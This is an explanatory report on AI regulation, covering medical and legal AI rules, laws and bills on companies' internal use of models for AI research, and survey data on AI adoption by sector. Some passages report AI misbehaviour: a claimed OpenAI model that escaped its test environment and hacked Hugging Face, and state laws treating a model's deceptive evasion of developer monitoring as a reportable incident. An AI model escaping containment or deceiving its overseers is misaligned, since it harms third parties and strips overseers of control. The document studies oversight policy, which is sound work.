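Illinois has come closest to banning AI therapy outright. A law passed in August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada also restricted AI therapy in 2025. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and limits the use of patients' data.

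Even the Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot can discuss someone's depression at length without making that claim. If people in Illinois moved from therapy apps to general chatbots, the ban would change who supplies the conversation and perhaps how safe it is, but it would free hardly any computing power.

Utah is relaxing a ban in stages through its prescription pilots. For Doctronic's chatbot, the state's waiver replaced the ban with a requirement that a doctor sign prescriptions. Spot checks backed by malpractice insurance were to replace most of the signatures later, but the pilot still required them in July 2026.

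A doctor's review can account for most of the cost of a renewal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot's computing costs 10 cents per renewal and the review costs $5. The review is then 98% of the cost, and making the model ten times cheaper would lower the total only from $5.10 to $5.01. As long as a doctor must sign, better or cheaper AI barely affects the price. The signature requirement also reduces demand for AI, but it mostly uses up doctors' time, which no AI laboratory could have used.

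### Europe postpones one barrier and adds another

The European Union's AI Act bans only a few AI practices and focuses more on "high-risk" uses. These include many AI medical devices, systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and tools that help judges research facts or interpret the law. A similar research tool for lawyers is generally not considered high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Having a trained person who can monitor the system and stop it may be enough oversight, so a person does not always have to sign off on each decision.

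These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The EU has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is unlikely to give hospitals much relief, because Europe's separate rules for medical devices still apply. Companies planning products with long development times also have to prepare for the later date now, so they bear some of the cost before the duties apply.

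The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products newly placed on the European market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link that appears likely if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

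The directive only changes who pays for errors. It doesn't require a regulator to approve the software or a doctor to sign anything. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, such as money a client loses in a lawsuit after bad advice. It is therefore likely to raise the liability barrier more for medical AI than for legal AI.

The directive may also reduce leakage, because it applies to products in general, and the maker of an all-purpose chatbot can't avoid it by staying out of the medical device market. But it does not treat information alone as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is defective software or closer to a book with a mistake in it. If they decide it is closer to the book, patients who move to general chatbots will lose much of the new protection.

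### AI that does the paperwork

AI might also make many of these rules cheaper to obey. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier predict that future AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision, so progress in AI will reduce the cost of regulating it. They suggest that lawmakers could write rules that take effect only once automation lowers compliance costs below a chosen level.

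Much of the friction in regulated sectors is work of this kind. Medical device makers have to compile test results, document changes and report accidents, and suppliers of high-risk AI in Europe will have to keep technical files up to date. Smaller companies might benefit most from automating it, since they often lack a compliance department. If automation works as O'Keefe and Frazier expect, today's measurements of the barrier will overstate its size in a few years, and any input diversion it causes should shrink too.

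Automation helps least where the law requires a licensed person or a process that takes time. Software cannot hold a law license in Illinois or New York, and generating documents faster does not shorten the time patients take to recover in a clinical trial. For example, if a new device needs four months of paperwork and eight months of trials, AI that cuts the paperwork to one month reduces the approval time from twelve months to nine. Further improvements to the AI could save at most one more month.

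Companies may also submit more applications if each one is cheaper to prepare. A regulator who used to receive 100 a year might receive 300, each longer than before, and would face the same problem as judges who receive three times as many motions. Regulators can use AI to read the applications, but somebody has to decide how far to trust it. Until then, some of the delay will move from the companies writing applications to the officials reviewing them.

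## What the law requires of AI research inside the companies

In medicine and law, a regulator must often authorize an AI device, or a licensed person must sign the document, before anyone relies on it. An AI company needs no such permission to have its newest model design experiments for the next one. The strong claim that this research is "unchecked" is not quite right, because California and the European Union impose duties that cover some internal deployment. But these are mostly duties to assess risks and report on them, and none limits how fast the research may go.

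### Why product rules miss internal use

Product safety law usually applies once a maker puts the product on the market. That timing makes sense if customers are the people in danger, since a faulty drill can't hurt its buyer while it is still in the factory.

An AI model can do a lot inside the company before it is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, while customers get versions that refuse harmful ones. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code and launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't. The internal version can therefore be more dangerous than the customer version, and product law is less likely to cover it.

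Liability is also a lower barrier inside the company. A patient harmed by a bad AI diagnosis may sue, but a company that uses its own model for research has no customer who could sue over the model's mistakes. If the model ruins a week of experiments, the company bears the loss itself.

Outsiders can still sue if an internal system harms them. The Office of Rep. Lieu says an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face might have a claim for damages whether or not OpenAI had released the model. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of one deters a company only from harm it could be made to pay for. Lawsuits offer little protection if the company loses control of a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

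Some other industries face regulators long before they sell anything. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must give the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing. Lawmakers could treat AI research the same way, but so far most of their AI rules focus on release.

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. The rules often don't make clear which internal systems they cover, companies assess their systems at intervals while the systems keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves what systems exist.

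### The European research exemption

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts an AI system if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" it and put it into service. The words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption too narrow to cover all of an AI laboratory's work, since a company that sells a model to customers can't claim that research is the model's only purpose.

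The law is harder to apply to an unreleased model that a company uses only for AI research. Kwon and Casper read the exemption as covering systems such as a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to study it. They think using AI to speed up the development of commercial models is product development and should not qualify. Their reading is plausible, but the exemption's boundary remains untested.

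A separate exemption, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so the exemption can end while the system is still inside the company. For example, engineers are developing a new model when they test whether it can repair training code, but they have arguably put it into service once they rely on it for daily repairs.

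Another difficulty is that the act distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose models inside them. Its scope provisions mention models only in connection with placing them on the market, and a company that only uses its model internally has not done that. Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text, helps close this gap by stating that a model should count as being on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

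The same recital would exempt models that companies use in purely internal processes from the duties, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", would always remain under the relevant duties. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties by themselves. The argument that the act covers internal AI research is therefore good but depends on several steps of interpretation. A company that used an unreleased model only in California could also argue that it had never put the model into service in Europe.

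Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. They must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process and notice of any serious incident.

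### California's reports and New York's register

California's SB 53 deals with internal use openly. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. They must:

- publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
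- review their risk assessments and safeguards before they release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally";
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and say whether internal use was involved.

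The framework must also explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 therefore covers automated AI research, but it gives the state no power to refuse permission for it. A company can report that its model does much of the work on the next one and that it considers the risk acceptable, and it has complied as long as the report is honest and it has followed its own framework.

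The law does not define "extensively". Five researchers might try a new model for a month, or a thousand copies of it might run experiments for a weekend. Either could count as extensive use, depending on whether use is measured by time, computing power or how much the company relies on the results.

California's legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also exempted the assessments of internal use from public disclosure, so the state receives the summaries in confidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every 16 minutes on average. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company, though a public finding that it had misled the state might.

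Some categories of critical safety incident apply only if someone is harmed. But FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* indicates that the state laws also count it as an incident when a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A company could therefore have to report a serious failure during internal research even if nobody outside the company noticed.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. The act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California, but the act lacks equivalent whistleblower protections. Companies will also have to register with the state's financial services department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. Officials will learn from the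 register which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies use internally.

Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. Three large states have now chosen to require safety frameworks and incident reports, and none has chosen to license research.

It is too early to say how well SB 53 works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to verify what they say. The verification part is less developed. Kwon and Casper found no independent way for the state to check the companies' summaries, which need not include the underlying test data.

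A year after the law passed, California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi also lists the response to recursive self-improvement as unfinished work. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information on safety incidents, according to the California Legislature. Because the report covers incidents, the public may learn little from it about internal use that goes smoothly.

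### Systems that change between reports

Quarterly reports suit a product that changes a few times a year, but an internal system can change every day as engineers retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it direct other models. The company can also make these changes without disrupting customers, who often need a product to stay the same.

Under SB 53 and RAISE, a company sets its own criteria for how much it must modify a model before new disclosures are required. For example, a company might treat a 5% improvement as significant while its system improves by 1% on each of 60 working days in a quarter. No single change reaches the threshold, but by the end the system is about 82% better (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82). The company would notice this in the first week if it compared each version with the last one it assessed, but it would never have to report a change if it compared each version only with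 the previous day's.

The European code ties new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power when it runs. This tracks real changes more closely than a fixed schedule would. But the company must reassess only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds, and the company itself decides whether it has such grounds.

The maker of an AI medical device needs the FDA to approve its plan for future changes, but an AI laboratory needs nobody's approval for the plan it writes.

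### What regulators cannot see

Officials can learn about a released model from customers who complain about it, outside researchers who test it and rivals who study it. When a model is used only inside the company, they depend on what the company tells them, an employee who speaks up or an accident too large to hide.

The federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied has strict rules, but they may not reach models that a company keeps to itself. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and the model itself if the Department of Energy asked, but officials can't ask for a system they don't know exists. It would also bar companies that don't take part from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the bill for years without triggering the ban, as long as it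 kept its best model in-house.

The same bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, lists automated AI development among the abilities that officials should analyze. Its sponsors were evidently worried about AI that builds AI, but they tied the only real penalty to release.

### Federal release checks and outside auditors

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House does not plan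 to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies knows the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework mentions internal use. But the order counts its 30 days back from a public release, and a model that a company keeps for its own researchers has no release date.

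The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Export law mainly controls who may receive a technology. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, so a similar order could in principle disrupt work inside a laboratory. But it would restrict who could use the model without limiting what research the model could do.

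On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord that covers more than the release of models. By the end of December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline.

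An auditor who monitors a company's models could examine unreleased ones, so the accord might cover automated AI research that the release checks miss. That depends on which "critical areas" the new internal controls are supposed to monitor. The companies and the government have not fully defined these areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). If the definition leaves out AI research, an auditor could fully comply with the accord without examining that research.

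Anthropic has gone further by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as its chief executive describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They could see how the company uses an unreleased model from day to day, which no quarterly summary can show. But the arrangement is voluntary, and no law would stop Anthropic from ending it.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

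### Bills that would limit automated AI research

Three federal bills would replace these promises with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ much more in how they would affect research inside a company.

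Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would affect AI research inside the companies most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Neither of the other two bills addresses self-improvement directly.

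The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it on its first day back in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a "true automated AI researcher."

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released the act's outline in November. Violators would face civil penalties and states could adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors published a draft on December 2 but have not yet introduced the bill.

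Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the checking. This resembles the approval process for new drugs, but a license for release leaves internal research largely unrestricted. It could even make internal use more attractive. A company waiting for its license would have a finished model it could not sell and chips it had reserved for customers, and it might use both to develop the next model. This is the only kind of barrier that could push computing power directly into AI research, because it blocks the sale of the model but not the company's own use of it.

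The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. But its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which covers risks that arise before release. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the July version with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill.

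Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). The Ban Superintelligence Act, as its name suggests, would prohibit a kind of system rather than a way of building one. A company might use AI throughout its research without breaking such a ban, as long as the resulting system stayed below the forbidden level. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress both to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

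The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, one of the milder proposals, would have CAISI track how AI systems develop later models. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research.

California may act before Congress does. On December 7, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that companies would also have to get their monthly safety reports independently verified, and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators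 introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

| Proposal | What it would do to automated AI research | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use, possible limits on capability growth and inputs, required human oversight | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | License before release, no direct limit on research | Announced December 3 |
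| FRONTIER Act | Independent assessments and power to block dangerous models, no binding safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban on self-improving AI until safeguards exist | Reported as planned in September |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal tracking only | Proposed |
| California's compute cap | Limit on the share of computing power for self-improvement | Introduced December 7 |

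None of these is law. The current Congress ends in early January, and any federal bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement bears on the strong claim. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and already uses the 20 that a 20% cap allows. If a ban on medical AI frees 5 units, the company can't move any of them into self-improvement. If lost medical revenue later shrinks its total to 95 units, its allowance falls to 19. The cap would block input diversion but leave the revenue effect in place. But if the company doubled its total to 200 units, it could use 40 for self-improvement, which may be why the bill provides for quarterly adjustments.

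Amodei has proposed another kind of speed limit, a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. He wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. As a hypothetical example, a company that needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the last could produce about four a year with no wait, three and a half with a 14-day wait, and two with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

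Amodei's proposal is stricter than what his company had been offering lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in October, Hashim (2026) judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is evidence of what the company would accept once lawmakers began writing clauses.

### Can a law define self-improvement?

Self-improvement is harder to define than a prescription, and people who oppose regulating it can fairly ask what exactly a company would have to stop doing. Kwon and Casper explain that the line is hard to draw because an AI system used for research inside a company does useful work and helps refine itself or its successor at the same time. A rule that covers too much burdens ordinary experiments, but companies will reorganize their work to fall outside a rule that covers too little.

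A coding agent might spend Monday fixing the company's billing software, Tuesday fixing the program that feeds data to a training run, and Wednesday speeding up a routine that the company uses both to train models and to answer customers. Only Tuesday's work is clearly AI research. Under a cap on computing power for self-improvement, someone would have to decide how much of Wednesday's work counts, and the company would have an incentive to call it customer service.

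A ban on fully automated research has the opposite weakness, because it is too easy to avoid. Ziosi describes recursive self-improvement as the point when AI fully automates AI research and development. Humans still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic, so it would not yet meet that definition. A company could avoid the ban for a long time by keeping one employee to approve the AI's decisions, even if that employee approved all of them.

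Legislators can write workable laws with vague terms. California passed SB 53 without defining "extensively". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tie its coverage to what a company spends on AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, so someone has to separate that spending from the rest. Regulators and courts can resolve unclear cases over time, but AI work may change faster than they can resolve them.

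Lawmakers can also avoid defining "self-improvement". The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would apply whether people or machines had done the research, so nobody would need to sort the agent's work into categories. But officials would have to measure capability, and a company might stop running tests that its model does too well on. Limits on inputs are easier to check, since officials can count chips, but they would slow human researchers as well. Enforcing a waiting period requires little more than two dates and a reliable record of what the model worked on. The objection is therefore strong against caps and bans that depend on the word "self-improvement", but much weaker against limits on growth, inputs or timing.

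### What binds today, and what does not

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI company to get permission before using its own model for AI research, or limits how much of that research AI may do. Large developers in California must have and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. In Europe, a company whose model falls under the AI Act must assess and reduce systemic risks, though its duties for a purely internal model rest on an untested reading of the act. Ordinary laws on damage and computer crime apply everywhere, and the US government has shown it will use export law against models it considers dangerous.

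Beyond that, the law only requires companies to report. California receives confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, along with notice of serious incidents, and New York will receive much the same from January. The outside auditors under the White House accord, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators and 14-day wait, are promises rather than legal requirements.

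The only measures that would slow automated AI research are still proposals: government tests before internal use, limits on capability growth, caps on computing power and compulsory waiting periods. Until one of them passes, companies that move chips and engineers into AI research must keep records and file reports, but no regulator can block the move in advance.

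## Usage data: which sectors use AI, who pays, and how far AI research is automated

We can't tell from the law alone how much AI hospitals, banks and law firms use. If barriers slow AI, regulated sectors should use less of it than other sectors that do similar work. Banks and insurers don't fit that prediction, and health care fits it only in part.

### Adoption by industry

In the survey period ending May 3, 2026, 19.8% of American businesses said they had used AI for some purpose in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance, which are among the country's most heavily regulated industries, compared with about 14% in retail, one of the least regulated.

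A longer Census questionnaire covers more industries. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that about 20% of health care businesses used AI, roughly the national rate. The share was close to 40% in professional services, which include law firms, and below 10% in construction, transportation, farming, and hotels and restaurants.

The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) has similar figures for Britain, from interviews between October 2025 and January 2026.

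| Sector | US businesses using AI | UK businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 62% |
| Professional services | nearly 40% | 54% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 48% |
| Health care (UK: with social work) | about 20% | 46% |
| All sectors | 19.8% | 41% |

The British figures leave out the roughly 14% of businesses that keep no digital data. If none of those use AI, the overall rate is about 35% instead of 41%. The two surveys also ask different questions, so it is safer to compare sectors within each country than to compare the countries.

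Health care trails finance in AI adoption by 14 points in the United States but by only two in Britain. Both countries license doctors and regulate medical devices, so if medical regulation greatly slowed adoption, the gap should be large in both. However, the British figure may reflect private clinics and care homes more than public hospitals, which could be slower to adopt AI.

The European Union's own statistics are less useful here because they omit finance. The Spanish version of the survey, INE's *Survey on the Use of Information and Communication Technologies and Electronic Commerce*, leaves out banks and insurers. Across the sectors covered, business use of AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* reported that use was highest among information companies, at 48.7%, followed by professional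 services at above 30%, with every other sector covered below 16%.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a tenth of the American businesses that received the longer questionnaire answered it, which gave some 117,000 responses. If businesses that use AI were more likely to answer, the true rates of AI use are lower than the survey's. That would distort the comparison between finance and health care only if this bias were stronger in one sector than in the other.

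### Allowing for the nature of the work

Chatbots handle text and numbers, so their usefulness to an industry depends largely on the kind of work it does. Bankers and lawyers spend most of the day on documents. Regardless of what the law allows, a chatbot can't help a nurse lift a patient.

Differences within health care fit this explanation. An older, narrower Census question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. By that measure, the share of outpatient care businesses using AI rose from 4.6% in 2023 to 8.7% in 2025, while the share in nursing and residential care rose from 3.1% to 4.5%, according to TechTarget. Nursing homes do more physical work than clinics, but they may also have less money and worse software.

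The official categories also make health care look further behind than it is. Drug companies are probably heavy users of AI, but government statisticians count them as manufacturers (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Allen also notes that the professional services category combines lawyers with advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms. The sector's high adoption rate therefore doesn't prove that law firms use a lot of AI.

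Large firms are also more likely than small ones to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI use among very large firms was between 50% and 60% in information, professional services and finance. So big banks don't clearly lag big software companies, even though they have far more rules to follow. AI adoption in finance also kept growing strongly in 2025, while it slowed in most other large industries.

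Businesses that don't use AI rarely give regulation as their main reason. American businesses with no plans to adopt it mostly said it did not apply to their operations, and about a fifth had safety concerns. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that companies cited lack of expertise and cost more often than regulation, and 41% of those with at least ten employees reported no barriers. Businesses in the EU were more worried about the law, naming legal uncertainty, data privacy and lack of expertise as three main barriers, according to *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026).

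These answers may understate the barriers. A pharmacist who can't lawfully let AI authorize a refill might well tell a survey that AI "does not apply" to the business. But the European answers may overstate the barriers specific to regulated sectors, because uncertainty about general AI and data law affects furniture shops as well as hospitals.

### What people do with it

A clinic that uses AI only to write letters to patients counts as an AI user, even if the law keeps AI out of its treatment decisions. Finding such barriers requires data on which tasks people use AI for.

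Anthropic's study of AI and the labor market compares the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with those that people give to Claude. Outside researchers had rated authorizing drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. The law is a likely reason, though the study also lists missing software, the need for human checks and the limits of the models as reasons people might not use AI for a feasible task.

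The study also found a wide gap between feasible and actual AI use in work that requires no license. In computing and mathematical jobs, a model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. If a hospital uses AI for a third of what is feasible, that alone is not evidence of a legal barrier, because computing and mathematical jobs as a group had about the same share.

Data on pharmacists' work are ambiguous in the same way. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, measured conversations in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (Anthropic, 2026). Conversations about better-paid work were generally longer. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about the tasks of statistical assistants, who earn about a third as much as pharmacists. Pharmacists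 may keep their questions short because they can't delegate the rest of the job to AI. They may also be looking up facts, which takes few tokens in any profession.

Businesses report little use of AI in their legal and compliance departments, and Garcia Luna suggests that professional liability may make them cautious. Yet *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, finds that large shares of active users bring legal tasks to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations. These findings can both be true because people outside the legal department also do legal tasks, such as a sales manager who asks ChatGPT what a clause in a contract means. Many workers used ChatGPT for legal tasks, but those tasks took up few messages, which suggests quick questions more than long drafting work.

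The same study found that writing documents, technical computer work and drafting messages were among the most common tasks in every major industry. Finance workers were more likely than others to ask about tax and financial matters, but most of their messages were still about the common tasks. Much of the AI use in regulated sectors is therefore office work that no licensing board controls.

Barriers seem to slow AI on particular tasks rather than across whole sectors, which limits how much computing power they can free for other uses. As a rough illustration, suppose health care uses 5 of an AI company's 100 units of computing power, and its adoption would rise without barriers from 20% to the 34% found in finance. If computing rose in proportion, health care would need 8.5 units, so the barriers free 3.5. The true number could be higher, because diagnosis may take more computing than writing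 letters, or lower, because some of the gap in adoption comes from physical work rather than barriers.

### Questions that leave the clinic and the office

When barriers keep people from getting a service in a regulated sector, some turn to general chatbots instead. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of Claude's chat use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and medical questions and investment advice are among the topics that grow. Most clinics and financial advisers are closed at weekends, so some people seem to be asking Claude for help they would otherwise get from a professional.

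But people also have time at weekends to think about their health and savings. If closed clinics were the cause, medical questions should rise more than questions on other personal topics, such as recipes. Even that difference would measure how hard it is to see a doctor at the weekend, without separating the effects of rules on medical AI from those of a shortage of doctors.

People can act on AI's answers to tax questions without institutional approval, because taxpayers may prepare their own returns with any help and file them personally. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions' share of conversations was eight times the daily average in May. Some of the people asking would otherwise have paid an accountant, while others would have read the instructions.

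This kind of leakage probably takes little computing power. In work-related conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation. Building an app used more than three times the median, or roughly 15 times as many tokens as an explanation or more. If health questions are like other explanations, a patient who switches from a medical AI service to a chatbot has little effect on the chips available for research. A patient who sends the chatbot hundreds of pages of medical records would use more computing power.

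Leakage can also happen at work, when employees use tools their employer has not approved. In Britain, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education in mid-2026, but only 35% of businesses with at least ten employees reported using it. The ONS suggests some employees may be using AI tools independently.

A gap like that can appear even if every employee has permission to use AI. For example, nine firms might have 10 workers each and a tenth firm 110. If only the largest firm adopts AI and everyone there uses it, 10% of firms and 55% of workers are users. The British figure for employees also includes self-employed people and people who use AI only to study.

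American surveys have the same problem. In late 2025, 63% of finance workers used generative AI for work, while about 30% of finance firms reported using AI. Early surveys found that much of the AI use at work happened without managers' approval or knowledge, but Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap between worker and firm surveys. Bonney and colleagues did find some workers using AI that their firms had not formally adopted, and others not using AI that their firms had adopted.

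None of these figures separates hospitals or law firms from other employers. They are consistent with doctors and lawyers quietly using general chatbots, but they don't show how many do so because of a rule.

### Who pays

The revenue effect depends on how much AI companies earn from regulated customers. Public usage data give only a rough idea of this, because subscribers pay the same whether they send ten messages or a thousand.

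Claude is used most for coding. In February 2026, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website and app, according to the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026). Their share was growing in the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software and pay for by the token. By June, people in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of the users Anthropic surveyed, close to those jobs' share of use, although such jobs are only 4% of American employment.

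Coding probably accounts for an even larger share of the income. Programmers choose Anthropic's most expensive class of model more often than people doing other tasks, and building software takes many tokens. As a hypothetical example, if 35% of conversations were about code and each used three times as many tokens as the others, code would account for about 62% of all tokens, and customers who pay by the token would spend most of their money on coding.

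Regulated customers are also important to AI laboratories, and those in finance may be the most important. The share of Claude's API traffic from automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. British finance firms also seem to buy their AI rather than build it, which makes banks and insurers good customers for the laboratories. Only 2% of the finance firms that use AI had used data to develop or improve AI systems, compared with 20% of information companies.

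Regulated sectors could be worth more to AI companies than the number of customers in them suggests. Among US public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had annual revenue of $2.3 billion, while the median company without an account had $210 million. Many banks, insurers and hospital groups are similarly large. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced also grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organizations that were already customers at the start. A barrier that keeps a hospital group from signing up today could therefore cost an AI company several times the value of the initial contract.

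### How the chips divide

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and the rest to serving customers. The split may have changed a good deal since then, because customer use has grown fast.

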